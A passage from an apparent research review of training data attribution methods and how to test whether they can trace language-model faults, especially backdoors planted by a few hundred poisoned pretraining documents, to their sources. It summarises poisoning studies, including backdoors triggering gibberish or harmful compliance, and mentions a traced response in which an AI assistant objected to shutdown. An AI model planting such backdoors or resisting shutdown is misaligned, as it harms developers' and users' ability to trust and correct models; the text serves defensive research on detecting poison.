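| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The influence functions had therefore found examples that mattered to abstention, even though deleting them had little effect. But rewriting gives the model 1,600 new responses to learn from, so its success doesn't show that the original responses caused the behaviour. Many of the selected prompts were questions without a reliable answer, which makes them useful for teaching abstention whatever the effect of their original responses. In three of the four models, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples worked better than rewriting the top-ranked ones, perhaps because more of the top-ranked responses were already abstentions.

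Relevance to the topic is only part of the explanation. Luo and colleagues also selected prompts using an activation direction that corresponds to unanswerable questions. Rewriting the responses to those prompts as refusals worked much less well, probably because many already were refusals. On OLMo2-1B, influence functions also selected better examples for rewriting than TRAK or simple gradient similarity.

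Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when they traced refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. With the original data, the model scored 84.1% on HarmBench, a test of such refusals. Deleting either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked examples lowered the score to 82.5%, and deleting random ones lowered it to 80.6%. Replacing responses with statements of compliance lowered it to 41.6% for the top-ranked examples and 63.1% for random ones. Replacing the top-ranked responses with refusals raised the score only to 85.9% and made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

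Deletion may have failed for at least two reasons. The influence functions may have estimated the effect of the original responses wrongly, or they may have been right about each example while the remaining 62,400 taught the same behaviour. The second explanation would fit the SafeTulu results, where deleting 5% of Tulu 3 made only a small difference and deleting 20% made a larger one. Luo and colleagues also tried deleting 800 and 3,200 examples and found no consistent trend, but 3,200 is only 5% of their data.

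## Poisoned and memorized documents in pretraining

Developers pretrain a language model on text from the public web, often hundreds of billions of tokens, before they fine-tune it. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker may be able to get documents into that text. Poison usually made up 5% or 10% of the data in the fine-tuning experiments, but the share an attacker needs in pretraining can be tens of thousands of times smaller.

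### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs as models and their training sets grow. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

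The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. It worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when backdoors triggered other behaviours. One backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor's success.

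Gibberish is easy to measure but not very dangerous, and more complex behaviours may need more documents. Souly and colleagues showed that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor during pretraining. They did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant, so it might not work in a finished product. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

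If 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a backdoor and 100 are not, then removing one of 500 should change almost nothing, and removing half should change little, because enough would remain. To remove the backdoor, an investigator would need an attribution method that could find somewhere between 250 and 400 of the 500 documents to delete.

The number of clean documents makes the search harder. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the largest training set would contain about 155 million documents. A detector that wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000 would flag about 15,000 of them along with the 250 poisoned ones. But an investigator who recognized one poisoned document might spot the trigger and find the rest with a text search.

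No published study appears to have tried to use attribution to recover such documents from a pretraining corpus. The closest test is probably by Li and colleagues, who used their representation gradient tracing method to look for 250 backdoor examples as well, but among 5,000 fine-tuning examples instead of 155 million documents. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) addresses the related problem of tracing malicious code completions to poisoned training files. One of the methods it compares sorts files into groups by their estimated influence and discards the groups unconnected to the malicious completion. Judging files in groups seems well suited to coordinated poisoning.

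### Influence functions for a 52-billion-parameter model

Until 2023, researchers had applied influence functions to models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023). Grosse, Bae and colleagues then applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. To do this, they had to reduce the computation for the inverse curvature and the training gradients.

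The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, so its matrix would have 10¹⁶ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC. Like SimpleLoRIF, it relies on the fact that a layer's gradient for a single token is the product of the layer's inputs, a, and the gradient at its outputs, s. The curvature is then the average of a product of two matrices, which the method replaces with the product of their averages:

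average of (aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ) ≈ (average of aaᵀ) ⊗ (average of ssᵀ)

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the entire other matrix. In this example, the two averages have only 100 million entries each, and a computer can invert them separately. EK-FAC then remeasures the curvature along each direction the two matrices define, which corrects part of the error.

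The method treats layers as independent. Grosse and colleagues also applied it only to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, so their estimates could miss influence that passes through the attention layers.

The larger problem was that computing gradients for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining itself, and a simple implementation would have to repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation.

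One was to preselect candidates with a text search, which picked the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. Only those got an influence score. The search adds up a weight for each shared word, roughly the logarithm of how rare the word is. In a corpus of 155 million documents, a word that appears in only 250 of them would have a weight of about 13, compared with 0.7 for a word that appears in half of them.

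Such a filter could work well for a backdoor if the trigger is a rare word and the query contains it. But if the investigator has seen only the bad response, or if the trigger consists of common words, the filter may discard every poisoned document before the influence function scores it, and a more accurate influence function would not help. The filter would probably also fail for emergent misalignment, because insecure code shares few words with violent advice.

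Grosse and colleagues warn that the filter biases the results and could hide some of the most interesting influences. One of their queries was a response in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. When they searched unfiltered data for the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a passage of fiction in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from its crew. The passage had a similar theme to the query but shared few words with it.

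The other approach was to process many queries together. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory, computed each training gradient once, and compared it with all of them. This let them search at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. A random sample of that size from Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, which had 260 billion tokens, would cover about 2% of it. The sample would include about five of 250 poisoned documents, which might be enough to reveal a trigger, but it would have only a 2% chance of including a particular document that appears once.

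Even a document with a high score might not have reached the final list. Grosse and colleagues usually left out sequences in which one or two tokens supplied nearly all the influence, because such sequences often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether these scores were errors or real effects. The rule may be sensible for ordinary behaviour, but it could exclude a poisoned document, whose influence might also be concentrated in a few tokens around the trigger.

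### How they checked the estimates

Grosse and colleagues compared their EK-FAC influence estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), not with retraining. They computed influence for 500 randomly chosen training examples at a time, using small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, a much slower iterative method, and better than gradient dot products. For the language model, the PBRF was itself an approximation.

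The check therefore supports EK-FAC as a fast substitute for older influence functions, but it provides little evidence about rare documents because the examples were random. Grosse and colleagues did not run this comparison on the three larger models, and they say they did not examine how well the PBRF captures the training effects people care about.

They mainly found that many sequences contribute to a typical response. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the eight cases they plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence had an influence above 1, the level at which adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the response's probability by about 2.7. These scores apply to one sequence at a time, so a coordinated group of sequences could still have a large combined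 influence. None of the queries had a known, planted cause.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) provide evidence from retraining much smaller models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They used EK-FAC to estimate how training sequences affected the strength of an induction head, a part of the network that continues repeated patterns. They scored every sequence from the stretch of training in which the head emerged, because a random sample might have missed rare but important ones. Retraining without the highest-ranked sequences, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the head, while removing random sequences had little effect.

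In most cases, however, the head eventually became about as strong as before. The highest-ranked sequences affected how quickly the model learned the pattern, but the rest of the data was enough to teach it. The experiment supports EK-FAC for a common behaviour with many causes, which is almost the opposite of a backdoor.

### Documents that state a fact

Later work has searched much more text, though with a smaller model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) scored, without preselection, all 365 million passages (about 160 billion tokens) that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. They studied fact tracing, which means finding the training text behind a model's answer to a factual question.

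Their method, TrackStar, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each passage, and divide every component by its usual size during training.
2. Use a random projection to shrink the gradient to 65,536 numbers.
3. Apply a curvature correction that also reduces the components common to all factual questions, such as those that reflect the wording of the prompt.
4. Divide the result by its length, as in renormalization.

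The stored vectors take up 87 terabytes, but they can serve any number of later queries.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard text search that matches words, and Gecko, which compares the meanings of texts. For 5,415 facts, they used another language model to judge whether the retrieved passages stated the fact. They also took one additional training step on each of the top ten passages and measured the average change in the probability of the correct answer:

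| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if the first passage states the fact, 0.5 if the second passage is the first to state it, and so on. Text search was clearly better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the model's answer more.

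Dividing by length produced most of the improvement among the gradient methods. Without this step, long, irrelevant passages with large gradients ranked highest, as outliers did in Barshan and colleagues' experiments.

The number of candidate sentences also mattered. On a smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank for finding the right sentence was 0.401 with about 300 candidates per fact, but 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to TRAK's measure of model behaviour and its lack of normalization. A good result on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method could find 250 documents in a pretraining corpus.

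The extra training step measures the effect of seeing a passage again, which can differ greatly from the effect of never having seen it. Suppose a model learned a fact from one passage and now predicts that passage almost perfectly. Another step on the passage will change the model very little, but without the passage in its training data, the model might not have learned the fact. The test therefore penalises low-loss passages, as the gradient scores do, which probably favours TrackStar over text search. Chang and colleagues chose this test because retraining such a large model many times was not feasible.

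Removing a document that states a fact may have little effect, most simply because other documents state the same fact. The model may also have guessed the answer without learning the fact. When Chang and colleagues asked where a man called Alemayehu Shumye had died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The top-ranked passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, so the model may have just associated the name with Ethiopia. If so, deleting a document that recorded Shumye's death would not change the answer.

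A model can also combine separate facts. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage stated only that he was born in Amsterdam. Word order may matter too, since Grosse and colleagues found that a sequence had almost no estimated influence unless the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. A document that states the relevant fact in the reverse order may therefore contribute very little to the answer.

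Tracing wrong answers is closer to the problem of tracing a fault. For 28.5% of the 1,592 facts on which the model was marked wrong, TrackStar found passages that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were correct alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor instead of a comedian. More often, the top passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing.

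These results also matter for preselection, because Grosse and colleagues' filter was a version of BM25. A filter that keeps 10,000 passages is much less strict than a list of ten, so it might still keep most of the passages that TrackStar ranks highly, but Chang and colleagues did not measure how many. Searching by both words and gradients is safer for an investigator. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compares different kinds of attribution method, also warns that relying on one kind may give an incomplete view of influence.

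### Memorized text and low curvature

Language models can recite some training passages word for word. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues found that this ability depends on directions in weight space where the average curvature of the loss is low. They approximated the curvature using the same kind of factorization as EK-FAC, then removed the low-curvature components from the weights of three layers in OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public.

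The edit reduced the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model completed exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. It also reduced recitation of well-known historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%, although Merullo and colleagues had not used the quotations to choose which layers to edit. Logical reasoning stayed at 95% to 106% of its original level, while recall of facts fell to between 74% and 86%, and arithmetic to between 66% and 74%. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on the most common kinds of fact.

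The finding is compatible with earlier evidence that the loss on a memorized example curves sharply, because each memorized example has sharp curvature in its own direction. If one document in a million has a curvature of 1 in some direction and all the others have none, the average curvature in that direction is only 0.000001. The average remains substantial in directions where many documents have curvature.

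Damping could therefore shrink the influence of these documents in particular. In a direction with a curvature of 0.000001, an influence function with damping of 0.0001 multiplies the contribution by 1/0.000101, or about 9,900, instead of 1,000,000, so the contribution shrinks about 100-fold. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the same damping reduces the contribution by only 1%.

Damping could change the ranking when combined with the low-loss penalty. Suppose a memorized document acts through the first direction and an ordinary one through the second, but the memorized document's gradient is only a thousandth as long because the model fits it so well. If everything else is equal, the ratio of the memorized document's score to the ordinary one's is 1,000 to 100 without damping and about 10 to 99 with it, so damping moves the ordinary document into first place.

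The idea that damping hides memorized documents is inferred from these two facts, and there are reasons to doubt it. Merullo and colleagues kept the directions that held 60% of the total curvature. The directions they removed held about 40%, so their average curvature was at least about 0.4 times the overall average. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to 0.1 times its average curvature, which would greatly shrink only the flattest of the removed directions. It isn't known how much of the memorization depends on those. Merullo and colleagues add that estimates of the smallest curvatures may be numerically unstable.

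Damping can also make an estimate more accurate if training stopped early. Bae and colleagues liken stopping early to a penalty on large parameters when the loss is quadratic. After 100,000 steps of size 0.1, the earlier formula for unfinished training would give a direction of curvature 0.000001 a multiplier of about 9,950, almost the same as the damped value.

The most direct evidence comes from *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025). In experiments on handwritten digits and photographs of clothing, with damping of 0.0001, discarding the low-curvature directions clearly lowered the linear datamodeling score (LDS). These directions therefore contain information about the effects of removing data. The paper also explains that iterative solvers handle them last, so stopping a solver early acts like extra damping. But the LDS uses random removals,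 so the experiments don't show whether damping hides memorized examples in particular. Testing this would require retraining a model without known memorized passages and comparing the results with estimates at several levels of damping.

### Sampling nearby models

Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the curvature at all. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from the trained model and take many small, noisy training steps, with a constant pull back towards the original parameters. This produces a sample of slightly different models. They record each model's loss on the training examples and on the query, and then calculate

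influence on the query's loss = −covariance(loss on the training example, loss on the query)

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight should lower the loss on the query.

The pull towards the original parameters acts as damping. For a quadratic loss, the sampled models vary in each direction in proportion to 1/(curvature + strength of the pull), the same multiplier as in a damped influence function. Too strong a pull would therefore hide the same low-curvature directions as too much damping. Kreer and colleagues prove that the sampling method and damped influence functions agree to a first approximation.

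The covariance also includes higher-order effects, which might help with memorized text. The low-loss penalty brings an ordinary influence score close to zero for a passage that the model reproduces perfectly. But small parameter changes can sharply raise the loss on that passage. If the query reproduces the same passage, its loss will rise too, so the covariance will be positive. Kreer and colleagues did not test this on memorized documents.

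On CIFAR-10, Bayesian influence functions predicted the results of retraining on random subsets about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than TRAK. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, EK-FAC did better, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling from language models. They also compared the speed of EK-FAC and the Bayesian method on language models of different sizes, using 400 training sequences and 18 queries. The Bayesian method was about 100 times faster on the largest models because it doesn't need to fit and invert the curvature factors first. They did not check the estimates from this speed test by retraining.

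The speed advantage disappears in a search through a whole corpus. The speed test used 2,000 sampled models, and each one has to process every candidate document. A forward pass takes about a third as much computation as a training step on the same text, so scoring the whole corpus would take more than 600 times as much computation as pretraining. The conference slides *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) give the method's current limits as about 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters. A random sample of 50 million tokens from Souly and colleagues' largest training set would have only about a 5% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

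## How to validate an estimate on rare examples

A convincing test on rare data needs training examples that are known to have caused the model's behavior, and it needs retraining to measure the effect of removing them. Most experiments have had only one of these. Researchers can get both by planting documents and training models with and without them, at least when the models are small enough to train many times.

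### A test with planted groups

The experimenter writes groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 documents. Each group teaches something that the model couldn't learn elsewhere, such as a fictitious fact or a response to a trigger. The models with and without a group share the same architecture, clean data and training schedule, and each version needs several random seeds. The test then has three steps:

1. Run the estimator on models trained with the group, and record the predicted effect of deleting all of it.
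2. Measure the actual effect, which is the difference in average behaviour between models with and without the group.
3. Compare the two separately by group size, leverage and memorization score.

The same runs provide the memorization scores. Leverage is harder to measure in a large network, but the experimenter can vary it roughly by writing some groups in the style of the clean data and others in a style that appears nowhere else.

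Planted groups can share training runs, which avoids the waste of training separate models for each one. Feldman and Zhang similarly used every network to estimate the effect of every image. With 40 groups and 32 runs, each group can go into 16 runs chosen at random, so that all 32 runs help measure all 40 effects. Each group is included or left out as a whole, so the test measures the effects of coordinated groups, which the linear datamodeling score can miss.

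This works only if the groups don't interfere with one another. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) checked this for a similar design. They planted book passages, biographies and test questions in the pretraining data of models with one and eight billion parameters, and randomly assigned each text between 0 and 256 copies. To keep the copy counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the planted texts. They also trained three models with only one kind of planted text each, and these behaved much like the model trained with all three kinds.

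The test should also include texts planted early and late in training, because an estimator that uses only the final model might do well on late documents and badly on early ones. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. Planting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them out across training.

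Naturally occurring facts are a poor substitute for planted ones. *Under the Influence* compares small language models trained with and without the sentences that link two entities, such as Paris and France. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 well-supported facts, and the model trained without those sentences lost only 261 of them. The others must have had some other support, or the model could guess them. Removing the sentences also corrected some answers. For example, with "Warsaw" gone from the data, the model could answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic.

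### Finding the planted documents

The easiest check is whether the estimator ranks the planted documents first. The CATT benchmark comes closest to testing this with different numbers of documents per fact. For this benchmark, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on 50 invented facts, using three seeds and 1 to 50 differently worded documents per fact. In one of the two tasks, each fact was a made-up function that always returned the same value. Recall was the share of a fact's N documents that the estimator ranked in its top N.

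As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall on the function task fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Look-alike documents, which copied the format of the query but described an irrelevant function, reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero.

These results show that a method can find a lone document and still miss most of a group. But they don't test extreme rarity, because a fact's documents always made up 2% of the training set, or 1% with look-alikes. A text search also did well throughout, since the function names were unique. Finding the right documents therefore doesn't by itself show that a method has detected an effect of training.

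The researchers linked the failures in the benchmark to two familiar problems, the low-loss penalty and the dilution of the few relevant tokens in each document. In one test with look-alikes, simple gradient dot products had a recall of 0.01. Recall rose to 1.00 after they replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, which removes the low-loss penalty, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens.

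However, the best number of tokens differed between the two tasks, and someone investigating a real fault doesn't already know which examples caused it, so they can't check which number works best. Any such setting needs to be tuned on one collection of planted groups and tested on another, preferably one that produces a different kind of behaviour.

### Deleting documents and retraining

A removal-and-retraining test can show that the top-ranked documents helped to cause the behaviour. It needs at least three comparisons:

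- deleting equally many random documents;
- deleting equally many clean documents that resemble the planted ones in subject or wording;
- deleting the whole planted group, which shows how much improvement is possible.

Random deletion is a weak comparison by itself. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that, in one test, even scores from untrained models beat a random baseline. Those scores can't reflect anything the model learned, so they probably reflect similarity between the examples. Deleting look-alike examples as a second comparison shows whether choosing by similarity would have worked just as well.

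The CATT researchers tested their changes on FTRACE-TREx, an older fact-tracing benchmark, and used a text search for comparison. They deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained with eight seeds. At the largest deletion, switching TRAK to the log-odds increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40%. Averaging only the top ten tokens, which had a large effect on CATT, changed the drop by at most six points in either direction.

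The test can also make a good ranking look useless. A method might find 700 of 1,000 planted documents, but the behaviour will persist if the other 300 are enough to cause it. Similarly, the conditional backdoor in Qwen3-8B persisted after almost a quarter of its poisoned data was removed. Deleting progressively more of the ranking helps, because it should eventually remove enough of a redundant group to stop the behaviour. But a very large deletion can also stop the behaviour by removing everything the model knew about the subject.

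### Predicted sizes and agreement between methods

Plotting actual effects against predicted ones shows whether the predictions are the right size. If the points for groups of 100 examples lie on a line with a slope of 10, the predictions for those groups are ten times too small. A developer could correct for this, but only for groups of that size and kind.

Good calibration at one number of documents is weak evidence of good calibration at another. For example, a backdoor might have no effect with 1, 10 or 100 documents and its full effect with 1,000. An estimator that adds up single-document scores might predict an effect 1,000 times as large for 1,000 documents as for one, and no single correction would make its predictions fit.

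Agreement between estimators is the weakest check, since two methods that use the same final gradients can share the same low-loss penalty. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that if two methods estimate the same effect and disagree, at least one must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. If they estimate different effects, both may be right. Repeatability isn't enough either, since K and Søgaard found that the methods least sensitive to random seeds were also the worst at detecting poison.

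### False alarms among a billion documents

A detector that does well in a small experiment can produce an unmanageable list when it searches a pretraining corpus. Take 250 culprits among a billion documents, and a detector that flags every culprit and only 0.001% of the clean documents. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, so

precision = 250 / (250 + 10,000) ≈ 2.4%

Its AUC is still at least 0.99999.

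The usefulness of this list depends on how many culprits it contains and how easy they are to recognize. With 250 culprits, someone reading the list in random order would reach the first after about 41 documents on average, and could then search for similar ones. If there were only one, reaching it would take about 5,000 documents on average. If the culprits look harmless, as insecure code or a subtly wrong answer might, the reader may not notice them at all.

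An estimate with a high AUC can still be useless for finding a few hundred documents among a billion. In Li and colleagues' conditional-backdoor experiment on Qwen3-8B, TracIn with the response loss had an AUC of 0.879 but an AUPRC of 0.481. The top tenth of its ranking contained about half of the poisoned examples and 5.5% of the others. At the same rates, a search of a billion documents would return about 55 million, including 126 of the 250 poisoned documents.

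Small benchmarks can't measure the low false-positive rates that matter. If a detector flags none of 10,000 clean documents, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 300,000 false alarms in a billion clean documents. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 clean documents with no false alarms.

### How many models to train

The number of runs depends on how large the effect is compared with the variation between seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level,

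runs per arm ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (standard deviation between seeds / effect)²

where an arm is the set of models trained with the group, or the set trained without it. If attack success varies by 5 percentage points between seeds and deleting the group changes it by 5 points, each arm needs about 16 runs. An effect of 2.5 points would need 63. Testing 40 groups at the 5% level would also produce two false discoveries on average if none of them had any effect, so a study of many groups needs a stricter threshold or a second set of runs.

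With too few training runs, even a perfect estimator will seem to fail. When K and Søgaard averaged leave-one-out effects over 20 models and compared them with averages over 20 others, the correlation was 0.595 for handwritten digits but 0.007 for letters. Hardly any estimator could have matched the measured effects on the letters, because the two sets of measurements were almost uncorrelated. An experimenter should therefore split the runs in half and report how well the two halves agree.

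Averages can also hide effects that appear in only some runs. *f-INE* describes two harmful data points. Deleting the first raises accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, and deleting the second raises it by one point in a tenth of runs. The average effects are equal, but 16 runs have a 19% chance of showing no benefit from the second deletion. The paper instead defines influence by how easily someone could tell from the results whether the data had been deleted, although measuring this directly takes hundreds of training runs. Experimenters should at least compare both the average and the spread of results, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that deleting an example can change one much more than the other.

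Measuring rare behaviours also takes many more responses from each model. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never misbehaving in 10,000 prompts. Detecting a fall from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000 takes about 235,000 responses per arm, or nearly 15,000 from each of 16 models, even if the rate is the same for every seed. Collecting more responses can't replace training more models, because it doesn't reduce the variation between seeds.

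The probability a model assigns to a particular bad response is much easier to measure, since it requires no sampling. But that probability could fall without the model becoming less likely to give other bad responses.

### Small models as stand-ins

Nobody can train a frontier model 32 times to check an estimate, so the retraining has to use smaller models. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether a change in training data affects small and large language models similarly. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten data sets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia or books, and the other four contained data selected by automatic methods. They compared the models' losses on six test sets.

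For large changes in data, the losses of a model with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of the largest model across the ten data sets, though it was trained with 175 times less computation. The share of variance explained (R²) was 0.99 on web text and 0.97 on a trivia test, but only 0.65 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The smallest models, which used 370 times less computation, tracked the largest model poorly on both SQuAD and the trivia test. A small model's losses could be useful even when its answers were no better than guesses, presumably because the loss changes before the answers do.

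These correlations don't cover rare behaviours. Training on Wikipedia instead of books changes nearly every document, whereas planting 250 documents in a corpus of millions would hardly change the average loss on web text. Agreement was also weaker on individual questions than on averages. On SQuAD, small and large models often responded differently to the same change in data.

Khaddaj and colleagues also used small image classifiers to compute TRAK scores for a large one. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the small model was 1,000 times smaller, so the small model's scores were about as good as the large model's. But 0.21 is already low, and tests on random subsets of the training data reveal little about particular rare images. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either model's scores could identify a rare training image responsible for a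 prediction.

Some evidence suggests that tests on small models would miss rare effects. Wei and colleagues found that their eight-billion-parameter model memorized texts with fewer copies than their one-billion-parameter model needed, so a number of copies that has no effect on a small model may be enough to affect a large one. But Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor needed a similar number of documents in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so a test on a small model would have been accurate for that attack.

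In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the same number of copies led to less memorization when the corpus was five times larger. Someone who shrinks both the model and the corpus must therefore decide whether to hold constant the number of planted documents or their share of the data. Souly and colleagues' results support holding the number constant, but that may not hold for other behaviours. Running the test at two or three model sizes would show whether the threshold changes, though the largest model could still behave differently.

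### What existing benchmarks report

Many evaluations test methods on errors that are not rare. *dattri* scores methods by their correlation with leave-one-out effects, the linear datamodeling score and how well they detect wrong labels. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* uses 50 random subsets, each half the size of the training set, and flips 10% of the labels. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) also mislabels 10% of its images. The share of mislabelled images that a method found varied widely across 50 trained models, so a result from one model can be due to luck even when mislabelled images are common.

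Several newer benchmarks use rarer culprits:

| Benchmark | What the method has to find | Share of the data searched |
|---|---|---|
| K and Søgaard | Poisoned handwritten digits | 10% |
| CATT | Documents that state an invented fact | 1–2% |
| Jiao and colleagues | Unsafe responses | Under 1% |
| *Under the Influence* | Sentences that link two entities | As little as 0.0002% |

The last of these is closest in rarity to poison in pretraining. For facts that the model lost without the linking sentences, at most 35% of an estimator's top ten sentences linked the two entities. Most of the others mentioned only one entity. Some of those may have influenced the model, so the answer key could be incomplete.

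The search was also easier than a full one, because it included every linking sentence but only five million others. If sentences average 25 tokens, the Wikipedia corpus has nearly 200 million sentences, so a full search would have about 40 times as many chances for a false alarm. The study also used only one seed. It left out facts with fewer than ten linking sentences, so its results don't cover facts with only one or two.

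Other benchmarks make the search harder by removing clues in the wording. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents, for example "Microsoft" with "Google". On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient cosine similarity ranked 63% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 31% for a text search. The text search had done better on CATT, where unique names gave it an advantage.

*DataDignity* (2026) trains models on fabricated encyclopedia articles and includes decoys called "anti-documents". It counts a ranking as correct if any version of the right article appears near the top. This test suits an investigator who needs only one lead, but it can't show whether a method would find enough of a group of training examples to remove the group's effect.

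None of these benchmarks combines very rare culprits, several doses and measured removal effects.

### Shortlisting first and retraining afterwards

A developer can use a score that takes little compute to shortlist training examples that may be influential, then retrain only to test the shortlist. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library, makes the first step practical for large data sets. It can store gradients in an index that finds approximate nearest neighbours, so it doesn't have to compare a new query with every document.

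The second stage should use new seeds and new prompts, because a shortlist built around one model's response may fit the quirks of that model. If deleting the shortlist removes the fault and deleting look-alikes doesn't, the shortlist contains at least part of the cause. The developer can then narrow down the cause by deleting half of the shortlist at a time. Finding a single responsible document among 1,024 takes ten rounds. If a redundant group of documents causes the fault, the search may fail in the first round, because deleting either half leaves enough of the group in the other half to cause the fault.

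Retraining can't identify a harmful document that the shortlist missed. If the first stage finds 60% of the documents that cause faults, it has a 40% chance of missing the cause of a single-document fault, however many models the developer trains afterwards. The result can be more misleading when a coordinated group of documents causes the fault, because deleting the 60% that were found may change nothing, and the developer may wrongly conclude that they played no part. Before ruling them out, the developer should search for near-copies, add candidates from a text search and a different kind of estimator, and repeat the deletion.

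Planting harmless test documents before training gives a rough estimate of how often the shortlist misses influential documents. If the shortlist includes 18 of 20 planted documents, its true recall for such documents is probably between 68% and 99%. That estimate applies only to influential documents that resemble the planted ones, and an attacker who knows how the shortlist works can write ones that look different.
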